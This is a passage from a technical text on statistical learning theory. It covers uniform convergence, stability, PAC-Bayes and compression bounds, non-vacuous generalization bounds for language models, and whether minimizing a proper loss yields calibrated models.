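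The second assumption has to cover every model the procedure might return, because the sample determines which one it returns. If there are finitely many models and perturbations, this raises ε only slightly. For example, a million possible models with a thousand perturbations each make about a billion models in all, which raises ε from 0.030 to 0.035 at n = 10,000. If the perturbed models are already in the class, ε does not change.

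Anyone with the training set can measure η by trying the perturbations, but ε involves R, so it has to come from a theorem or from other data.

The result does not rule out improvements smaller than η + 2ε, which can be large. Even if no member of the family would lower the training risk further, so that η = 0, R might still fall by up to 0.07 when ε = 0.035. For the forecaster under squared loss, this allows an overstatement of up to √0.07, or about 26 percentage points. Reducing that limit to five points would take nearly eight million examples.

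The fair coin that landed heads seven times in ten illustrates this on a small scale. Under squared loss, the generalization gap is 0.08 for the ERM model q = 0.7 and zero for q = 0.5. The two gaps sum to 0.08, so moving from 0.7 to 0.5 can lower R by at most that much. It lowers R by 0.04.

### Comparing a model with its perturbed version

Much of the 2ε is unnecessary. The chain of inequalities allows for the worst case, in which the sample understates the risk of the returned model by ε and overstates that of the perturbed model by ε. But the two models usually give the same or nearly the same answers, and a sample of unusually easy examples lowers the training risk of both. The argument depends only on the change in risk, so we can apply concentration to that change directly. For each example, let Dᵢ be the loss of the perturbed model minus the loss of the original. The average of the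 Dᵢ is ΔR̂ and their expectation is ΔR.

Suppose two classifiers, fixed in advance, disagree on 1% of inputs, and each error counts as a loss of 1. The loss difference Dᵢ is 0 wherever they agree and at most 1 in size elsewhere, so its variance is at most 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of Dᵢ, from −1 to 1, and not its variance. At n = 10,000 it gives a one-sided width of 0.024, the same as bounding the two risks separately and adding the widths. This is wider than the limit known without any sample, since classifiers that disagree on 1% of inputs cannot differ by more than 0.01 in error rate.

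Bernstein's inequality does use the variance v. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ΔR ≥ ΔR̂ − √(2v ln(1/δ) / n) − 2 ln(1/δ) / 3n.

With v = 0.01, the two subtracted terms are 0.0024 and 0.0002, about 0.0026 in total. If the perturbed classifier is no better on the sample, with 95% confidence it is better on the population by at most 0.0026. When the sample determines the model, the comparison also needs a union bound. A union bound over a billion such pairs gives a width of 0.0085, still below 0.01.

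Bounding the difference in risk directly also helps when a perturbation makes a small change to every answer. Suppose that each candidate model attaches one confidence to all its claims, as the forecaster did, and that a perturbation lowers this confidence by g. Under squared loss, Dᵢ then takes one value for correct claims and another for wrong ones, and the two values are 2g apart. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives a width proportional to g. With the same million models, thousand perturbations and 10,000 examples as before, the width is 0.069g. Correcting a forecaster that overstates its confidence by g would lower its population risk by g². If the correction does not lower R̂, then g² is at most 0.069g, so the overstatement is at most about 7 percentage points, compared with 26 when the two risks are bounded separately. The advantage grows with more data, because halving the permitted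 overstatement takes four times as many examples with the direct bound and sixteen times as many with separate bounds.

In practice nobody knows v, because it is a property of D. In *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, Maurer and Pontil (2009) replace v with the sample variance, which makes the constants in their bound larger. For a sample variance of 0.01, their bound on the difference between the two classifiers is 0.0044.

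They also propose a learning procedure based on the bound, which minimizes R̂ plus a penalty for the variance of the losses. They show that if some best model has zero variance, the excess risk of this procedure falls in proportion to 1/n, and they give an example where this condition holds but the excess risk of ERM falls no faster than 1/√n. Some perturbation of the model this procedure returns may well lower R̂, because the procedure accepts a higher training risk in exchange for a more reliable estimate. An argument that assumes no such perturbation remains after training would not apply to this model, even though it can have lower population risk than the one ERM returns.

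### Slopes and stationary points

Many perturbations are small changes to a model's parameters θ, and for these the slope of each risk matters. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2017) proves uniform convergence for slopes. If a model has p parameters and n is large enough compared with p log p, then with high probability the gradients of R and R̂ differ by at most a constant times √(p log n / n) everywhere in a ball of parameter values. The same holds for their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe curvature.

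If the gradients of the population risk R and the training risk R̂ differ by at most s everywhere, then moving the parameters a distance t changes the two risks by amounts that differ by at most st. The change in R̂ therefore estimates the change in R with small error when the step is short. A bound on the difference between the two risks at each point does not guarantee this.

Mei and colleagues need several conditions for this:

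- The gradient on a single random example must have light tails, roughly like those of a normal distribution, and the Hessian must satisfy a somewhat weaker condition of this kind.
- The Hessian must vary smoothly with the parameters.
- The parameters must stay within the ball.

A further condition on R makes it possible to match its stationary points, where the gradient is zero, with those of R̂. Wherever the gradient of R is close to zero, the curvature in every principal direction must be clearly positive or clearly negative, and the gradient must not be close to zero on the boundary of the ball. With enough data, each stationary point of R then has exactly one counterpart in R̂, of the same type, so minima correspond to minima and saddle points to saddle points. Counterparts are at most order √(p log n / n) apart.

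This is much stronger than the transfer result. A minimum of R̂ and its counterpart in R are about s/c apart, where s is the difference in slope and c is the curvature, so moving from the first to the second would lower R by only about s²/(2c). That reduction is of order p log n / n, whereas the 2ε from Hoeffding's inequality shrinks only like 1/√n.

Mei and colleagues apply these tools to specific problems. In one, the model predicts a binary label by passing a linear function of the inputs through a smooth increasing function, and the loss is squared error. Once n exceeds a constant times d log d, where d is the number of inputs, R̂ has a single local minimum, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. For a mixture of two equally weighted normal distributions, R̂ has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the distributions.

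The condition on curvature excludes many models whose parameters are redundant. Li and colleagues, who allow some flat directions at saddle points, give the example of estimating a matrix in the form UUᵀ. Rotating U leaves the product unchanged, so if U has more than one column, R is flat in some direction even at its minima. They deal with this by treating all rotations of U as a single point.

Redundancy also limits how far the theory applies to neural networks. Zhou and Feng (2017), in *The Landscape of Deep Learning Algorithms*, prove similar results for deep networks that are linear or use the sigmoid function, with bounded weights and inputs. The correspondence covers only stationary points with no flat directions. In a deep linear network, multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged. A minimum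 with nonzero weights therefore has a flat direction, so the correspondence does not cover the minima that matter most. The bound on the gap between a linear network's training and population risks also contains the factor r²ˡ, where l is the number of layers and r limits the size of each layer's weights. With ten layers and r = 2, this factor is about a million.

Two risks that are close in value can have very different local minima if their slopes differ. Suppose there is one parameter θ, with R(θ) = θ²/2 and R̂(θ) = R(θ) + 0.001 × sin(10,000θ). The two risks never differ by more than 0.001. But the slope of the sine term reaches 10, while the slope of R is at most 1 between −1 and 1, so R̂ has about three thousand local minima in that interval. At one of these near θ = 1, every step shorter than 0.0005 raises R̂, yet moving to θ = 0 would lower R by about 0.5.

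Jin and colleagues show that sampling produces something like this in a very simple model, a single rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, w·x) for a weight vector w and input x. With normally distributed inputs and noise, R is smooth everywhere except at w = 0. In the region they study, the only local minimum of R is the true weight vector, and the two risks differ by at most about √(d/n), where d is the number of weights. But the gradient of R̂ jumps across the plane perpendicular to each training input, so the smoothness condition of Mei and colleagues fails.

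Their method of averaging R̂ over a neighbourhood still finds the true weights to within a distance a, and the number of examples their theorem requires grows like d⁴/a³, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also distinguish what the data determine from what an algorithm can find in reasonable time. If an algorithm can evaluate R̂ an unlimited number of times, rather than only polynomially many, the tolerable gap between the risks no longer shrinks as the number of parameters grows.

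This is all consistent with the transfer result. In the ripple example ε is 0.001, so the result allows R to fall by at most 0.002 under any perturbation that does not lower R̂. The move from θ = 1 to θ = 0 lowers R̂ by about 0.5, so a family that contains this move has an η of about 0.5 at that local minimum. A family that contains only steps shorter than 0.0005 has η = 0, but the conclusion covers only those steps, none of which could lower R by more than about 0.0005 anyway. To rule out a flaw that raises R by 0.5, training must reach not just a local minimum of R̂ but a point where no perturbation large enough to remove the flaw, such as lowering every confidence by ten points, would lower R̂.

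## When bounds over a whole class say too little

The transfer result in the previous section requires an upper bound ε on the generalization gap of every model training might return. The usual way to get one is to bound the gap of every model in the class. For large neural networks, this gives an ε close to 1, which is no help because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Networks that fit random labels

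Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, matched every training label both times. Its test accuracy was 86% after training on the true labels and 10%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. A larger Inception network matched 95% of a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

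Bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity depend on the model class, the number of examples and sometimes the inputs, but not on whether the labels are true or random. The same bound therefore applies to both versions of the small network. With random labels the gap was 0.90, so the bound must be at least 0.90, even though the gap with true labels was 0.14.

The experiment also counts against the suggestion that training reaches only a small part of the class and that a bound over that part would be tighter. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the same training procedure reached the models that memorize noise. Explicit regularization (deliberate restraints on fitting the sample) doesn't account for the small gap either. The small Inception network scored 89% on the test images with random cropping of the images and a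 penalty on large weights, and 86% with neither.

Both versions of the network also satisfy the R̂ version of premise 2 when R̂ is measured as error rate, because their training error is zero and no perturbation can lower it. That premise therefore holds whether the network is right on 86% of new images or on 10%.

### What a vacuous bound leaves open

A bound is vacuous if it allows every value that was possible anyway. A gap of 0.9 and a gap of zero both satisfy a bound of 1, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that the gap is large. The bound is wide because it has to cover the worst model in the class and, with VC dimension, the worst data distribution too. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a guarantee that holds under every distribution requires a class of finite capacity. A procedure can still do well under one particular distribution without such a guarantee.

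We need fresh data or a lower bound to show that the gap between population risk and training risk is large. Sterkenburg and colleagues give a lower bound for models that fit noisy labels perfectly. If the best possible classifier is wrong on a fraction q of new examples, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least q, however large the sample. The model may still be close to the best possible, in which case no perturbation could lower its population risk by much.

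In an argument about perturbations, then, a vacuous bound leaves the joining premise unproved. It does not show that the premise is false.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's construction

Researchers responded to the random-label experiments with bounds that accounted for the training procedure, for example by covering only networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of these bounds on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

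Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any refinement of the uniform bound could work. They considered a collection of training samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and only the models that the procedure returns on those samples. The tightest uniform bound is the smallest ε such that |R − R̂| ≤ ε for every such model on every such sample. They constructed a problem in which this ε is close to 1 even though the trained model rarely errs.

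Each input has two parts. The first is x₁ = 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so x₁ reveals the label. The second, x₂, is normally distributed noise with an average squared length of 32, spread over many more dimensions than there are examples. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Training starts with both weight vectors at zero and adds each input multiplied by its label, which gives w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ.

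Multiply the classifier's output by the true label, so that a positive number means a correct prediction. The x₁ part always contributes 2nu · 2u = 4. The contribution of the noise depends on the input:

- On a fresh input it is close to zero, because independent noise vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The total is about 4, and the prediction is correct.
- On a training input it is about 32, because w₂ contains that input's own noise. The total is about 36, which is also correct.
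- On a training input whose noise has been reversed in sign it is about −32. The total is about −28, and the prediction is wrong.

Reversing the noise in the whole training sample therefore produces a sample on which the classifier is always wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. If δ is at most ¼, any collection of samples with probability 1 − δ must contain some sample together with its reversal. The classifier trained on the original has R near 0, but its R̂ on the reversed sample is 1, so ε must be near 1.

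The reversed sample makes R̂ overstate R. A bound only on how far R can exceed R̂ would avoid this problem, but Nagarajan and Kolter think it would be hard to adapt existing techniques to give one-sided bounds. Such a bound also wouldn't be enough for the transfer result, which needs one direction for the returned model and the other for the perturbed model.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units. The network learned to tell which of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, a point lay on. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives a sample with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified all of these points, although its test error kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple overall but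 has tiny irregularities around the training points.

### The reply: bound a substitute model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that in such problems no class containing the returned model has a small uniform bound. They apply uniform convergence to a substitute model g instead. For any g,

E[R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] = E[R(f̂) − R(g)] + E[R(g) − R̂(g)] + E[R̂(g) − R̂(f̂)].

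The middle term is the generalization gap of g, which a uniform bound can control if g comes from a suitable class. The first term compares f̂ with g on the population, and the last compares them on the sample.

Their example resembles Nagarajan and Kolter's. Inputs are strings of, say, 40 bits, and the label depends on whether at most half are 1s. The procedure returns a classifier that is wrong only on mirror images of training inputs, in which every bit is flipped. With 1,000 training examples, its error rate is below one in a billion, but it gets nearly all of the mirrored sample wrong. To build the substitute, they redraw the first k bits of every training input at random, along with the labels, and average over the resulting classifiers. This leaves the expected population risk unchanged, so the first term is zero. Their bound on the expected gap of the original classifier is then about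 0.007 for k = 20 and 0.000005 for k = 30.

Redrawing every bit would make the decomposition useless, because g would no longer depend on the sample and the last term would equal the gap in question. A good substitute keeps enough information about the sample to resemble f̂ but discards enough to have a small uniform bound. Negrea and colleagues also find one for linear regression, by training on the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. In both cases they can compare f̂ with g because they have an explicit formula for what training returns, which nobody has for a large language model.

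### Learning without uniform convergence

In stochastic convex optimization, a model is a vector h of length at most 1, and the loss on each example is a convex function of h that changes by at most the distance h moves. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) showed that such problems can be learnable even when uniform convergence fails. In one of its constructions, an example is a list of d fair coin tosses, one for each coordinate of h. The loss is the length of h after setting to zero every coordinate whose toss came up tails. The best model is h = 0, which has zero loss on every example.

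Suppose there are 10 examples and 10,000 coordinates. A given coordinate comes up tails in all 10 examples with probability 1/1,024, so at least one coordinate almost certainly does. Let h be 1 at one such coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Its training risk is zero, so it is an empirical risk minimizer, but its population risk is ½. Multiplying h by 0.5 leaves R̂ at zero and lowers R to ¼. More examples do not solve the problem if d is large compared with 2ⁿ.

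ERM might return h = 0 instead, since that also has zero training risk. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a small addition to the loss can make a bad model the only minimizer. Minimizing R̂(h) + (λ/2)‖h‖², which penalizes long vectors, works for every problem of this kind.

The proof uses algorithmic stability. A procedure has uniform stability β if replacing one training example never changes the loss of the returned model on any example by more than β. This implies

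|E[R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)]| ≤ β.

To see why, take a training example z and a fresh example z′. Because the two are interchangeable, the expected loss on z equals the expected loss on z′ of a model trained with z′ in place of z. Replacing that one example changes the loss by at most β.

For the penalized procedure β is at most 4/(λn), a standard result that *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) restates. The penalty itself is at most λ/2, so

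E[R(f̂)] ≤ R(f*) + λ/2 + 4/(λn).

With λ = √(8/n), the last two terms add up to 2.83/√n regardless of the number of dimensions d, which is 0.028 for 10,000 examples. But the same paper reports that the error in uniform convergence can be of order √(d/n).

Like Maurer and Pontil's procedure, this one can return a model whose training risk is above the lowest it could reach. The excess here is at most λ/2 = 0.014, so the transfer result needs an η of that size.

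Stability can also give a version of the joining premise without a bound over a class. Let T be a perturbation fixed in advance. If training has stability β, and training followed by T has stability β_T, then the expected changes that T causes in R and R̂ differ by at most β + β_T. This result holds only on average over samples and for one perturbation at a time.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues prove in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* that a suitable form of stability is necessary and sufficient for learning, even in problems where ERM fails and another procedure succeeds. In ordinary classification and regression, uniform convergence is also necessary for learnability. Learnability means success under every distribution, so this does not contradict Nagarajan and Kolter. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence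 may still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds under one distribution.

Uniform stability has the same problem as Rademacher complexity for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues observe that it does not depend on how the examples are labelled, so a value of β that holds for true labels must also hold for random ones. The gap with random labels is 0.90, so β must be at least 0.90. Weaker kinds of stability do depend on the labels, but Zhang and colleagues report that they have been difficult to use. The weakest is equivalent to bounding the gap itself.

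### Bounds that depend on the returned model

A PAC-Bayes bound can be narrow for one model and wide for another in the same class. Choose a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data. After training, choose any distribution Q, and make each prediction with a model drawn from Q. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

E_Q[R(f)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(f)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

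KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over models drawn from Q. It measures how far the data have moved Q from P. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 1,000 nats gives a width of 0.10. The divergence can stay small if many models near the trained one fit the sample about equally well, because Q can then spread over them.

The guarantee applies to the randomized predictor, not to the single network that training returned. Nagarajan and Kolter add that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their constructed problems.

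Description-length bounds are a special case of the Occam's razor bound from the previous section. Fix a way of writing models as strings of bits so that no model's string is the beginning of another's. A model whose string has C(f) bits then gets the weight 2^(−C(f)), and these weights sum to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + B √((C(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

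where B is the range of the loss. For the 1.6-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10, storing each weight in 32 bits gives a width of about 19. To bring the width down to 0.1, someone would have to describe the whole network in about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes.

Unlike VC dimension, description length can distinguish true labels from random ones. There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images, so a model that reproduces a random assignment almost always needs at least about 166,000 bits. The width is then above 1, which is consistent with a gap of 0.90. A model that fits the true labels might have a much shorter description.

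Sterkenburg and colleagues object to using such bounds to explain why deep learning works. The bounds are narrow only if models that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code, and that fact about the problem itself needs explaining. The objection matters less for an argument about a particular trained model. Once someone has compressed that model, the bound holds regardless of why the model was compressible, as long as the code was fixed before the data was seen.

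### Bounds for language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their training loss is the average log loss on the next token. Description-length bounds are more complicated for this loss because it has no upper limit and the tokens in a document are not independent.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, smoothed the model's predictions by mixing in a small share of uniform guessing, so that no token had a probability near zero. They treated whole documents as the independent examples. Since there are far fewer documents than tokens, they had to compress the models so severely that their output was ungrammatical.

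Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. Given the preceding tokens, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value is zero on average. The running sum of these differences is a martingale, and concentration inequalities for martingales don't require independence. Azuma's inequality, the martingale counterpart of Hoeffding's, gives a bound of the same form as the one above, with n now the number of tokens.

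They applied it to LLaMA2 models on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, after quantizing the models (rounding the weights so that each takes up only a few bits). At two bits per weight, the bound was 4.28 bits of loss per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Uniform guessing would score 14.97. The larger model fitted the text better but had a worse bound because its description was longer.

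### Finzi and colleagues' bound

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, replaced Azuma's inequality with one that uses the spread of the losses, much as Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's. Let Xᵢ be the loss on token i, and let Yᵢ be a prediction of that loss from the earlier tokens alone. Suppose Xᵢ never exceeds Yᵢ by as much as B. Then with probability at least 1 − δ

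(1/n) Σ (E[Xᵢ | earlier tokens] − Xᵢ) ≤ Bc + s√c, where c = ln(m/δ)/n.

The quantity s measures the spread and is at most twice the root-mean-square difference between Xᵢ and Yᵢ. The number m counts the settings tried when calculating s, which was 1,000 in the experiments. Yᵢ is set to the average loss the model would have if its next-token probabilities were correct. Everything on the right-hand side can therefore be calculated from the model and the training text, as in Maurer and Pontil's bound for independent examples.

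To cover every model that training might return, they add the length of the model's description to c. For p parameters stored in b bits each,

c = (p/n) b ln 2 + ln(m/δ)/n.

Write f for the trained model, f_q for its quantized version, and f_s for a version both quantized and smoothed. If the vocabulary has W tokens, the final bound is

R̄(f_s) ≤ R̂(f) + c ln W + s√c + √(2c) + [R̂(f_q) − R̂(f)].

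Here R̄ is the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the size of each term for a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. These values make c about 1/9.

| Term | Source | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
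| c ln W | Length of the model's description | 1.22 |
| s√c | Spread of the losses | 0.03 |
| √(2c) | Smoothing | 0.47 |
| R̂(f_q) − R̂(f) | Quantization | 0.10 |

The total is about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of about 2. The bound is far from vacuous, since uniform guessing has a loss of about 11. Azuma's inequality would have made the largest term 2.6 instead of 1.22.

They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They chose versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and quantized them to four bits, leaving out the largest model because it did not quantize properly. The bound improved with model size. The spread of the losses fell roughly as 0.27 + 8,337/p^0.54, and the error from quantization fell too. But the terms for description length and smoothing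 made up most of the bound and did not fall, because c is constant at a fixed number of bits and tokens per parameter. With four bits and a vocabulary of 50,000, those two terms add up to about 2 nats.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model absorbs from its training text, using the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so c should fall as models and datasets grow together. At the sizes they tested, the resulting bounds were looser than those from quantization but improved steadily with scale.

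### The size of the bound and the size of a perturbation

A typical perturbation has a much smaller effect than 1.8 nats. Consider again the forecaster that states 70% and is right 60% of the time. Under log loss, correcting it to 60% lowers its expected loss by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats.

The bound is about 80 times as large and covers only one of the two models being compared. Reducing the smoothing term alone to 0.02 nats would require c to be about 500 times smaller.

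Applying concentration directly to the change in loss gives a tighter bound, as it did in the previous section. If every token were a claim like the forecaster's, the correction would raise the loss by 0.154 when the claim is right and lower it by 0.288 when it is wrong, a range of 0.44. With c = 1/9, Azuma's inequality gives a width of 0.44 × √(c/2), or about 0.10 nats, which is still more than four times the possible gain. At three bits per parameter, the width would equal the possible gain with about 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

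But most tokens are not claims of this kind. If the correction affects one token in a hundred, the gain in average loss falls by a factor of 100, to 0.00023, while the width falls only by a factor of 10, to 0.010. A bound for a large language model can therefore show that the model has learned a great deal about text without ruling out a flaw in a small share of its predictions.

The models in the bound also differ from the trained one. In the example, smoothing gives about a tenth of the probability to uniform guessing, so the probability of a token can fall from 99% to about 89%. That change is as large as many of the perturbations in calibration arguments.

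R̄ also keeps the contexts from the training text and redraws only the next token, as Efron's true error keeps the inputs and redraws only the labels. It is therefore not the full population risk, and it gives no guarantee for a question that never appeared in training. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, their estimate of R̄ had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. But GPT-2 came in only four sizes, and larger models tend to do better on almost any measure.

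### Two bounds from 2026

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, bound the risk on new documents for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. To do so, they assume a particular statistical model of text, in which the probability of the next token combines a factor common to all documents with a factor specific to each document. Their bound shows how the risk depends on the number and length of the documents, the vocabulary and the size of the network. In real text most tokens have negligible probability, which the assumed model does not allow. Kong and colleagues present the model as a starting point for analysis.

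Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study a later stage of training, in which a model earns a reward whenever an automatic check accepts its answer, for example to a mathematics problem. The answers are random, and their distribution depends on the model. To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues add random noise to the model's score for each token and choose the token with the highest total. With the right noise distribution this is equivalent to ordinary sampling, and the noise no longer depends on the model. For N training prompts and k answers to each, a reward between 0 and 1, and a change to the model that takes C bits to describe, the expected reward on new prompts is at least the average training reward minus

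(1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2N).

With 10,000 prompts, many answers to each and a 100-bit change to the original model, the bound is about 0.06. Only the change counts towards the description length, because the original model was fixed beforehand. This holds only if the prompts played no part in the original model's training.

To keep the change short, Zhu and colleagues first train a model in the ordinary way, then teach its behaviour to a copy of the model from before that training, adjusting very few parameters. The copies kept 84–97% of the ordinary models' performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the copies' actual accuracy. The guarantee does not extend to the ordinary models they learned from.

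## Does minimizing a proper loss produce a calibrated model?

Overstating every confidence by ten points adds only 0.01 to a forecaster's expected squared loss, and most of the bounds in the previous section are too wide to rule out a flaw of that size. The basic theorems on calibration do not need such bounds, because their premises and conclusions are both about population risk. Applying these theorems to a trained model is harder because it does require such bounds.

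### Exact calibration

A loss is proper if predicting an event's true probability p minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other prediction does. Squared loss and cross-entropy are both strictly proper. For squared loss, predicting q gives an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest only when q = p.

Let f(x) be the probability that a model assigns to y = 1 for input x, where the label y is either 0 or 1. Let p(v) be the frequency of y = 1 among all cases where f(x) = v. The model is perfectly calibrated if p(v) = v for every value v that f takes, except for values with total probability zero. A post-processing function κ replaces each prediction v with κ(v), using only v and not x.

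Błasiok and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing function κ lowers its population risk. Consider all the cases in which the model predicts v, and let p(v) be the fraction of them in which y = 1. Post-processing replaces v with κ(v) in every one of these cases. If the model is calibrated, p(v) = v, so v already has the lowest expected loss and κ cannot improve on it. Averaging over v shows that no κ lowers a calibrated model's population risk. If the model is not calibrated, choosing κ(v) = p(v) never raises the expected loss and strictly lowers it wherever p(v) differs from v. Under squared loss, the total reduction is the average of (v − p(v))².

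A calibrated model need not be a good one. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. But this forecast is the same every day, so it carries no information about which days will be wet, and no post-processing can improve it.

The proof also works for the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each training example. In that case, a model matches the frequencies in its sample exactly when no κ lowers R̂. This condition can differ greatly from the one for D. For example, if a model states a different probability for every training input, the frequency at each value is a single label, and the κ that lowers R̂ most replaces each stated probability with that input's label.

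Minimizing population risk under a proper loss over decision trees gives a calibrated tree because, as Błasiok and colleagues point out, post-processing a tree only changes the numbers at its leaves. Minimizing training risk doesn't guarantee calibration on the population. A tree grown until each leaf holds one example predicts 0% or 100% everywhere, so it is perfectly calibrated on its sample but may not be calibrated anywhere else.

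### Approximate calibration

Neural networks cannot easily represent every κ, and nobody needs them to be perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only post-processing of the form κ(v) = v + η(v), where η is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that η never changes by more than v does. The post-processing gap is the most that such a κ can lower the population risk under squared loss:

pGap(f) = R(f) − min over κ of R(κ(f)).

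The smooth calibration error measures how strongly the model's errors correlate with some smooth function of its stated probability:

smCE(f) = max over η of E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))],

where η runs over the 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. (The minimum and maximum are strictly an infimum and a supremum.) For every model and every distribution,

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE.

The proof expands the square to show that adding βη(f(x)) to the model's output lowers the expected squared loss by 2βs − β²E[η²], where s = E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))]. Since η² is at most 1, choosing β = s lowers the loss by at least s², which gives the left-hand inequality. Choosing β = 1 lowers it by at most 2s, which gives the right-hand inequality. Clipping outputs to the interval from 0 to 1 can only lower the loss further.

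The forecaster that says 70% and is right 60% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a post-processing gap of 0.01, so the left-hand inequality can be exact. For the right-hand inequality, suppose a model sees two equally common questions and gives "yes" a probability of 49% on the one whose answer is "no" and 51% on the one whose answer is "yes". Its smooth calibration error is 0.0049 and its gap is 0.0097, almost twice the error.

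That second model is off by 49 points on the usual measure, the average distance between v and p(v). Its smooth calibration error is small because it is close to the model that states 50% for both questions, which is perfectly calibrated. The usual measure jumps from 0 to 0.49 as soon as the two stated values differ, while smooth calibration error changes continuously and stays within constant factors of the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated model.

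For cross-entropy, post-processing has to act on the log-odds, which a network computes just before its final step. Suppose "yes" is right 10% of the time on one question and 90% on another, and a model outputs probabilities of almost 0 and almost 1. Its smooth calibration error is about 0.05, but its cross-entropy grows without bound as those probabilities approach 0 and 1, so correcting them could reduce the loss by any amount. Błasiok and colleagues recover the same kind of two-sided bound by limiting corrections to the log-odds to at most 4 and using a matching definition of calibration error.

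When the distribution is D, these are all theorems about R. Błasiok and colleagues write in a footnote that they "avoid generalization concerns", but they do use the difference between the two risks to explain why calibration has varied across generations of networks. The small networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated, the image classifiers of the mid-2010s were poorly calibrated, and many later networks are well calibrated again. They argue that the mid-2010s classifiers fitted small datasets completely, so lowering the training loss had become very different from lowering the test loss. This is plausible, but the generations also differ in architecture and training method, which they list among the things calibration depends on.

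Błasiok and colleagues also suggest an argument for calibration that does not rely on training loss. If adding a layer would noticeably lower the test loss of a state-of-the-art network, its builders would probably have added one. Here premise 2, the claim that no available perturbation lowers the risk, concerns held-out loss, and it is the builders who look for improvements until none remain. This requires that they try the extra layer and are able to train it well, which Błasiok and colleagues call strong assumptions.

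### Logistic regression with unlimited data

A model can minimize a proper loss on the population and still be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input, x. Half the cases have y = 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have y = 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of y = 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

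Logistic regression makes the log-odds a straight-line function of x. In this example, the logistic model with the lowest population risk has log-odds of about 1.45x. It is overconfident where it predicts 75%, because the true frequency there is 50%, and underconfident where it predicts 90%, because the true frequency there is 100%.

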